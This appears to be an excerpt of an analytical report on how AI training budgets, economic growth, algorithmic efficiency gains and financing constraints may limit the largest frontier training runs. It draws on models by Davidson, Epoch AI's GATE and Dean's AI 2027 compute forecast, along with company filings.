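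Most published growth forecasts are far below 30%. In a simulation by RAND, an American research institute, AI that fully replaces workers adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, which RAND calls an upper bound. In the most extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Either would delay the ceiling by at most about four months. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine sets of estimates. In the sceptical ones, the economy barely differs from today's.

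### Davidson's spending equation

Davidson built a simulation of the feedback between AI and the economy. He splits the cost of the largest run into two factors:

cost of the largest run = world spending on AI compute × share of it used for that run

World spending doubles about every three years. Davidson based this on the growth of chip revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The share grows much faster once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. In the simulation, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson writes that the share then triples each year, but he also gives its growth rate as 72%, which by his convention is a doubling. His totals fit the doubling better.

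Together, the two factors multiply the cost of the largest run by about 2.6 each year after the wake-up. A few years later, the run uses about a tenth of the world's AI compute, that share stops rising, and growth in the run's cost slows to about 1.25× a year. Spending stops growing faster than the economy when it reaches about 1% of world GDP. Like Cotra, Davidson caps spending at a fixed share of GDP, but he applies the share to an economy about four times as large and lets AI add to that economy's growth. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in training budgets also rises by four percentage points.

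AI raises GDP in the simulation by taking over tasks. If AI automates a share x of them, people move to the tasks that are left, which multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Developers can also run far more AI workers than there were people, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, total output is multiplied by at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies GDP by between 1.25 and 1.95, and automating half multiplies it by between 2 and 8.

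Across 10,000 simulations with different inputs, the median time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years (10th to 90th percentile: 0.8 to 12.5 years). The median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same assumptions about how much compute it takes. In his central case, Davidson attributes about two years of the difference to spending a larger share of GDP on training runs, and about six to early AI systems speeding up research and the economy.

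The economy also accelerates late. A decade before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years, which is ordinary growth of a little over 3% a year. Growth is about 9% a year five years before full automation and about 33% two years before. Davidson thinks even these rates are too high, because he left out delays in putting AI to use. If he is right about the timing and training costs keep following their recent trend, a developer would reach most ceilings before faster growth could raise them much, unless full automation is only a few years away.

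The spending equation is the weak part. Davidson does not model why anyone would invest, and he calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". Companies can reinvest revenue, or impressive demonstrations can attract outside money, but the simulation represents both only as an assumed growth rate. That rate, a doubling every three years or about 26% a year, has already proved low in one respect, because the largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

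### GATE and its missing ceiling

*GATE* has no cap on AI spending at all. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among competing uses:

consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

The planner maximizes the value of consumption over all future years, counting later consumption for less. Spending another dollar on AI is worthwhile as long as it adds more to future consumption than it takes from consumption now. More investment lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Epoch AI describes this loop as the core of the model.

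Building too fast is what mainly restrains the planner. If u is the new compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, the average price of that compute, compared with its normal price, is:

price multiple = ((1 + a × u)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × u)

Here a sets how soon bottlenecks appear, and χ sets how steeply costs then rise. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2 because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. If a is one year and χ is 3, for example, adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. About 30% of existing compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

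Even so, Epoch AI reported that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. This makes some sense within *GATE*, because if AI will eventually do all the work that now earns $50 trillion a year, $25 trillion is only six months' wages. The economists on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted another result, that world output grows by 23% in 2027 under the default settings.

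Epoch AI took the $25 trillion as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI. A sceptic can instead conclude from the same gap that the model is wrong, since investors would otherwise be ignoring one of the largest profits in history. Epoch AI itself lists the planner's immediate use of 20% of world output among the model's unrealistic predictions, and links these to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice it would often need robots.

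A simpler reason not to treat the figure as a forecast of budgets is that the planner owns everything, so it doesn't have to persuade a lender or worry that a rival will keep the profits. It also knows how much compute full automation will take. Two optional extensions make the planner more cautious, one for uncertainty about automation and another for research benefits that go to other people, but neither adds competing companies. GATE is better evidence of what AI investment could be worth to society than of what any developer could raise.

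### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much computing that would take and who would pay for it. The scenario's leading developer is fictional, but Dean based its early figures on OpenAI's. The last two rows below follow from his numbers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
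|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Leading developer's compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Spending on training runs | $2.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | About $24 billion |
| Training as a share of revenue | 60% | 46% | 36% | 17% |

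Dean based the $1 trillion on chip supply and cost, not on AI revenue. He estimated how many chips manufacturers could make, with advanced packaging and fast memory as the bottlenecks, and how much each chip would cost to own. Sixty million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each come to $900 billion, close to his total. He projected revenue separately by extending OpenAI's growth and gradually slowing it.

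Spending and revenue have so far grown faster than he forecast. Companies were approaching $1 trillion of capital expenditure on AI in 2026, a year earlier than he expected, although his total may not cover the same things. Anthropic's reported revenue run rate in July was already above the $50 billion that he expected the leading developer to reach by the end of the year.

But in Dean's forecast, revenue grows 35-fold from 2024 to 2027, while spending on training runs grows only tenfold. As AI takes over research, the developer shifts compute from training to experiments, whose share of its compute rises from 4% to 35%. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. If it is roughly right, rising revenue could fund much faster progress without a proportional increase in spending on training runs.

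None of these three models derives a training budget from a developer's revenue. Davidson assumes how fast spending grows, the planner in GATE has no revenue, and Dean projects revenue and compute separately. The first step of the argument therefore rests more on the companies' record than on any model.

### Who keeps the gains

Rapid revenue growth doesn't guarantee profit. If several developers sell equally good models, they will cut prices until customers keep most of the benefit. Competition hasn't stopped revenue growth so far, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to earn most of the money in the frontier market. Every other company that mainly develops models had revenue below $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. But Anthropic overtook a much larger rival within months, so a lead in this market may not last. The third step would still hold if prices fell, because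 the economy grows whether developers or their customers keep the gains, but developers would have no more money of their own.

Developers have less time to earn back their costs when rivals can copy their methods cheaply. A trained model can run on any number of chips without further training, so most of the expense comes before the first sale, and a rival that learns the methods avoids part of it. The reply is that a rival still needs chips to serve customers, and a lead of a few months can be long enough to recover the cost. For example, a developer that has $65 billion in annual revenue and keeps half after paying to serve its customers would recover the cost of a $13 billion run in about five months. With the same revenue, recovering the cost of a $100 billion run would take more than three years, and rivals would almost certainly have caught up by then.

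Investors might also lose patience. Heninger extrapolated the growth in the total capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised. If it continued, the three would have received over 60% of the money that American venture capital funds manage by July 2027, and more than all the wealth in the world by July 2033. He concluded that AI would have to generate substantial new wealth for the trends to continue. The companies have since earned more than they projected, and they can also borrow or turn to sovereign wealth funds. But a loss of confidence could still cause the failure that investors fear, because a developer that cannot finance its next model never earns the revenue that would have repaid the loan.

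The fourth objection is that when revenue grows faster than compute, each chip has to bring in more revenue. Anthropic's reported revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. If its spending on compute grew 4× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that spending rose about 2.2× over the same period, and revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled. A developer can achieve this by raising prices, using fewer operations per answer, or moving chips from research to serving customers. Prices can keep rising only while the models do increasingly valuable work. Moving chips raises revenue now but leaves fewer for the next training run, which weakens the case that revenue growth allows larger runs.

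Dean's forecast avoids that trade-off because revenue rises for each chip that serves customers. His figures imply revenue of about $48,000 a year per H100-equivalent in 2024 and about $78,000 in 2027. That increase is modest if AI can replace skilled workers, but it would be hard to achieve if competition is driving prices down.

### From a thousandth of the economy to a large part of it

The two developers together earn $105 billion a year, about a thousandth of world output. The record up to August 2026 strongly supports the claim that better models bring in money that can pay for larger runs. It provides little evidence on whether AI will replace a fifth of cognitive work or speed up economic growth, because an industry of this size can grow very fast without changing the rest of the economy.

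You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would equal today's world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. They are unsure what drives the growth. If it comes mainly from more people adopting current models, it will slow within a few years as the market fills up. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, then about threefold in 2024, and the jump from coding agents in 2026 could fade in the same way. If each improvement in the models opens up new kinds of work, growth could continue for much longer. On the present trend, the leading developers would match the largest technology companies in revenue within one to two years. A company of that size could pay for a $100 billion run. But if a developer spent 20% of its revenue on a run, one costing 1% of American GDP would require revenue of about $1.5 trillion, or 5%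 of GDP.

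## The view that efficiency matters more than budgets

Capability follows effective compute, which grows both when developers spend more and when they find better training methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while budgets grow 3.5×, better methods contribute almost as much as the extra money on a log scale (ln 3 ≈ 1.10, ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25). If efficiency grows 10× a year, one researcher's recent best guess, better methods contribute nearly twice as much as the extra money.

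On this view, a budget ceiling would slow progress less than the slowdown in training compute suggests. Suppose the leading developer's budget growth drops from 3.5× a year to 3% a year, while FLOP per dollar keeps rising 1.43× a year. Training compute then grows about 1.5× a year instead of 5×, which is a quarter of the earlier pace on a log scale. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute grows 4.4× a year instead of 15×, which is 55% of the earlier pace on the same scale.

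That assumption is very uncertain. Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have been improving, and about whether they would keep improving at the same rate once budgets stopped growing.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a result and track how much compute it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that choosing an easier or harder target could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

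Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Simplified, it is:

error = a ÷ (N × gᵗ)ᵖ + b ÷ (D × hᵗ)^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a base year. Each year, better methods multiply the effectiveness of each parameter by g and of each token by h. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g × h a year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of a little under 3× a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms did.

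The equation measures only how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For a broader measure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed:

capability = s × ln (training compute) + quality

The slope s is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The estimate of s comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, and averages 0.168. Among leading models, capability rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×. Small errors in s change this result a lot because s is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

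Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to the simple method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and a mean weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability was 57× a year. Individual lines ranged from about 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched with far less compute about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference.

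Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, took such results as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also thought the result was due to a few models that made up for poor algorithms with a lot of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and still got 16× and 44×, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. Despite their disagreement, the two made fairly close forecasts of how much less compute it would take a year later to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold.

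### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute. These developers already know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). A developer at the frontier has no larger model to distill. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate, as far as public information allowed. The budget argument depends on progress at the frontier, so the 16× to 60× figures are probably too high to use in it.

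The measures also cover different improvements. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, which has improved quickly since reasoning models appeared. Benchmark scores reflect some of those gains, but they can also rise because developers train for the tests or because a model uses more computation on each answer. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort without counting the extra cost of running it, which makes recent models look cheaper to train.

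All three estimates compare models that developers chose to build, and those choices weren't random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that if the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the estimates attribute algorithmic gains to compute and are too low. They are too high if those developers use less compute. Anson Ho, who was lead author on both Epoch AI papers, accepted in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his 2024 estimate.

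| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error after pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.8× to 5× (1.5× to 64× on updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 57× | 2× to 200× around his own guess of 20× |
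| Ho's review | Judgement covering all training | About 10× | 2× to 50× |

Other figures seem to support 3× or 4×. Dario Amodei guessed about 4× a year in 2025, and a study of the price of running models found about 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating this agreement as confirmation, because one of these numbers is about the cost of running models and the others are about training them. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year, but not a much more precise estimate.

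### Gains that appear only at large scale

The main challenge to the efficiency view is that growing budgets may have produced much of the measured gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models instead of comparing published ones.

They began with a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed for a given error by less than half. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before Transformers arrived in 2017. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9×, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7×. Both figures are far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implies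 for 2012 to 2023.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy error target to 29× at a harder one. A Transformer without the later improvements trailed the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

Extrapolating the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 as the "Chinchilla" rule, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a log scale, and both provide larger gains in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×.

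So efficiency could seem to rise every year without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer.

Training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year, so a yearly efficiency gain of 63% means that efficiency rose with compute to the power of 0.35 (ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1). If all algorithmic progress depended on compute in this way, effective compute would grow 8.7× a year while training compute grew 5×, but only 1.7× a year once training compute slowed to 1.5×. On a log scale, progress would fall to a quarter of its former pace, the same drop as in raw FLOP, so efficiency would not reduce the ceiling's effect on progress.

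The experiments are too small to confirm this extreme case. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Ho's review, written before the paper's latest revision, gives a total of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, about six times the current figure. The larger scale explains only about a factor of two of that difference. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test better training data or reasoning methods. Ho and a colleague estimate that, on some benchmarks, the first reasoning models brought a gain equal to about ten times more pre-training compute, though they cost more to run.

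Better data may be the largest part of what the study left out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and data sets for each year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data improved efficiency 12× and the newest recipe 3.7×. Together they improved it about 15×, or 1.57× a year. These gains all compare old and new versions at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest of five compute budgets tested, so none of them came from scaling up. If 1.57× a year were all that a developer could count on at the ceiling, growth in effective compute would slow from 7.9× to 2.3× a year, or 41% of the earlier pace.

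That figure is probably too low for a frontier developer. The experiment left out post-training and private methods, and some of the changes it tested help mainly by keeping very large runs stable. But most of the data gains came from filtering the same public web pages more carefully, and gains of that kind will eventually run out. Small models may also benefit more from clean data than large ones.

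Ho gives another reason to doubt that scale explains everything. Models kept improving in the year before his review although training compute hadn't grown much, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. A developer whose budget had stopped growing could still find new methods that worked at its existing scale, and would miss only the extra benefit that old methods bring as runs get larger.

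### The compute that research uses

Finding new methods also takes compute. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and ran its own small tests for *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). A member of the team wrote in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has also said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

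A reply on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that researchers could in principle use careful small-scale work to predict which methods will work well in large runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that researchers' effort can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. Experiments would still need compute, but both arguments suggest that if growth in research compute slowed, progress would slow by less.

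The effect on experiments also depends on which budget stops growing. Final runs have taken only a small share of research compute, so a cap on the cost of a single run would not affect most experiments. If a developer's whole compute budget levelled off, compute for experiments would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, unless the developer diverted chips from serving customers or from final runs.

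### How far Cotra underestimated algorithms

Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. The AlexNet result alone implied about 1.7× a year, but she chose a lower rate, partly because researchers improve fastest on the benchmarks they measure. If the true rate was 3× a year, algorithmic efficiency grew 243-fold over five years instead of the 3.7-fold she expected. That 65-fold difference equals nearly five years of growth in effective compute at the 2.4× a year implied by her inputs.

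Ho, citing Scott Alexander, writes in the review that this error may have put Cotra's median date for transformative AI, around 2050, more than a decade too late. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the 243-fold gain came from larger training runs, and Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress at a given scale was less wrong than it looks.

### Whether efficiency lowers or raises budgets

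A developer that can get more from each dollar may decide to spend more or less in total. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread to developers with less money, as long as better performance stays useful. The largest investors' advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can now improve their accuracy very little.

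We can use a simple model to see when budgets rise. Let S be the spending on a run and A its efficiency in effective FLOP per dollar, which both cheaper chips and better algorithms raise. The run's effective compute is then E = S × A.

If the developer only wants to reach a fixed target, it spends S = E ÷ A, so a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the budget by 90%.

If the value of the model is instead k × ln E, every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value. The developer chooses S to maximise k × ln (S × A) − S. Another dollar adds k ÷ S of value and costs one dollar, so the best budget is S = k. Efficiency makes the model more valuable but doesn't change the budget, because ln (S × A) = ln S + ln A and ln A doesn't depend on S.

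If the value is k × E^β, with β between 0 and 1, each doubling multiplies the value instead. The best budget is where another dollar adds exactly one dollar of value:

β × k × A^β × S^(β − 1) = 1

S = (β × k)^(1 ÷ (1 − β)) × A^(β ÷ (1 − β))

The budget now rises with efficiency to the power of β ÷ (1 − β).

| Value of the model | Best budget after a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.1× |
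| k × ln E | Unchanged |
| k × E^0.25 | 2.2× |
| k × E^0.5 | 10× |
| k × E^0.75 | 1,000× |

In the power-law case, the best budget is always a share β of the model's value, which allows a rough check. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about 14% of its revenue, so β is 0.14 if a year's revenue measures the value of its models. Budgets would then grow only about 1.3× a year in response to efficiency growing 4.3× a year (3× from algorithms and 1.43× from hardware). For efficiency alone to explain budget growth of 3.5×, β would have to be about 0.46, meaning developers would spend nearly half of a model's value on its final run. Developers plan for future revenue, so 0.14 may be too low. Still, most of the growth in budgets probably came from a rising k, as customers found more uses for AI and investors expected more from it.

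The model describes one developer acting alone. When rivals adopt the same method, prices may fall and the developer keeps less of the value. But in a contest such as financial trading, where a slightly better AI model can win most of the profits, an efficiency gain may push everyone to spend more. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the share of the economy spent on AI compute rises if businesses readily replace workers and other inputs with AI as it gets cheaper, and falls if they don't.

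Spending on ordinary computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 as they became cheaper. It then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted one already had one. Epoch AI expects AI spending to avoid this decline as long as AI keeps taking on new kinds of work.

### What happened after DeepSeek

The V3 model, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is close to a test of this view. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or better, with roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. That figure is plausible for the final run alone, since a tenth of Llama's estimated $50 million is $5 million.

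A tenfold saving in five months would equal a rate of about 250× a year, but Llama was probably inefficient to begin with. Epoch AI regards V3 as one more step in a long trend. V3's main innovations should also help in the largest runs, so they gave leading developers a reason to build larger models as well as cheaper ones.

The leading developers spent far more after R1, a reasoning model built on V3, made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. Many commentators had responded to R1 by predicting that AI companies would need fewer chips. Grok 4, which xAI released seven months after V3, cost about 90 times the figure that DeepSeek had published. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent more than twenty times the $433 million it spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest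 work*.

This rules out the fixed-target case for the leading developers as a group, but it doesn't show which of the other two applies. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025. If k grew in proportion to revenue, budgets would have more than quadrupled even in the logarithmic case, where efficiency has no effect on them. The companies had also made many of their spending plans before V3 came out.

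GPT-5 is a partial exception, since better post-training shrank its final run even as OpenAI's total research budget kept growing.

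## Which limit a leading developer reaches first

A company's total budget and the cost of its largest run can move in opposite directions, so a limit on one can take effect years before a limit on the other. To carry out its largest run, a developer has to want to start it, have enough money, chips and power, and finish before its chips and methods are out of date.

### The company's bill and the cost of one run

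Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Over the first nine months, this spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter.

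The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and a 2025 figure for Anthropic that the blogger thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill in 2025 | $7.3 billion | $16 billion |
| Latest figure | About $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | About $50 billion (plan for 2026) |
| Recent growth | 4× a year | 3× a year |

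If a company's bill is steady over the year, one run takes this share of it:

share of the yearly bill = share of the company's chips × months of training ÷ 12

For example, a three-month run on 30% of the chips takes 7.5% of the bill. A nine-month run on half the chips takes 38%.

There are two ways to estimate the real share. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of its models. If final runs take 10% to 23% of that, the range given earlier for OpenAI and MiniMax, they account for between 7% and 15% of Anthropic's compute bill, or $2.6 billion to $6 billion a year. Extending the cost trend from Grok 4 instead gives $1.8 billion to $3.1 billion for the largest run at the end of 2026, or 5% to 8% of a $40 billion bill. Neither method uses the cost of an actual 2026 run, so 7% is only a reasonable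 guess.

If the largest run takes 7% of the company's bill, its share could grow more than fivefold before it needed half the chips for nine months. If the bill's growth slows to 1.7× a year while the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5× a year, the run would reach that point after 2.3 years, or after 4.9 years if its cost grew 2.4× a year. A limit on the company's budget could therefore take two to five years to limit its largest run, though experiments and customers would get a shrinking share of the chips in the meantime.

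So far, Anthropic has not had to take chips away from research to grow its revenue. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while the share for research and internal use rose from about 52% to 66%. Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025, based on press reports, falls between those two splits, at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

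### Money

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If its compute bill keeps quadrupling each year, it will spend about $100 billion in those twelve months, roughly two-thirds of which is already under contract. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop it before late 2027.

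The following year looks much harder, because on the same trend the bill would be about $410 billion. If revenue only doubles each year, it would reach about $210 billion, leaving a gap larger than all the cash Anthropic has now. Anthropic's planned listing could raise up to $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which would cover about half the gap. If revenue also quadrupled, there would be no gap.

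Most of the money for hardware comes from the large cloud companies that rent it out. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion, or about 2.4% of American GDP. They have given no total for 2027 but have said spending will rise significantly, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely.

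The four companies can't fund this growth in spending from their own cash for long. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure at the four and Oracle combined is growing 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before it invests, is growing about 23%. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that AI infrastructure took 41% of the large cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023, and that the investment bank Jefferies expected it to take 92% in 2026.

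Epoch AI's trend lines crossed at around the third quarter of 2026. The lines for individual companies crossed in early 2027 for Alphabet, Google's parent, in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and in 2028 for Microsoft. Alphabet and Meta spent more than they brought in sooner than their trend lines implied, in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon, according to Fitzgerald. One quarter can be misleading, and Alphabet's also included a European fine and a large purchase of inventory.

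If the lines cross at $800 billion a year and both trends continue, the five companies will need about $380 billion a year from outside after one year and $1.1 trillion after two. Lenders could probably supply the smaller amount. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their borrowing to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Companies can also sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion that way. But $1.1 trillion a year would be several times anything they have raised so far.

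Analysts seem to expect a slowdown at about that point. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives forecasts of $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. But the analysts' record is poor. Their forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026), and forecasts several years ahead are probably even less reliable.

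If Anthropic's bill keeps growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, the two will together be spending about $1.1 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2028. At the prices given at the start of this report, a year's rent is between 23% and 47% of what the hardware cost, so they would be renting hardware that cost $2.4 trillion to $4.7 trillion. The analysts expect the cloud companies to spend about $3.1 trillion on everything from 2026 to 2028. Either the analysts are wrong again by a wide margin, or growth in the two developers' bills slows by 2028.

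For now, lenders seem willing to fund the largest developers. Epoch AI examined the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of which investors arranged before the company's revenue took off. The largest part is $34.5 billion, which a separate company borrows to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to absorb most of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion it doesn't back pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers.

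The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is a tighter bottleneck than compute. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data centres can cost $50 billion, and a forecast of demand that implies almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030. The executives on its panel came from smaller cloud companies, which lack Google's or Broadcom's credit, so both views may be right about the companies they describe. A weakness of the guarantees is that the same few suppliers provide many of them, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt those suppliers and their customers together. Google, which backs much of Anthropic's data-centre debt, already has $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own.

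Investors have become choosier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value after its October results and Amazon lost about 7%, while Microsoft gained about 4%. AI spending wasn't the only reason for Alphabet's fall, because shareholders were also worried about slowing growth in Google's search business. Oracle is the weakest of the companies as a borrower, and S&P Global has downgraded it to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

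Money would also limit Google DeepMind, but Alphabet pays for its chips, so the limit depends on Alphabet's cash and on how much of its hardware Alphabet rents to others, including Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which may have been almost as many as OpenAI had.

### Chips

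Companies with money to spend are already having trouble getting capacity on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered late, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital expenditure wasn't buying enough to meet demand.

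This is good evidence that supply limits companies' total compute today. Chip factories are less clearly the cause, because Microsoft's delay could have come from unfinished buildings or missing power connections.

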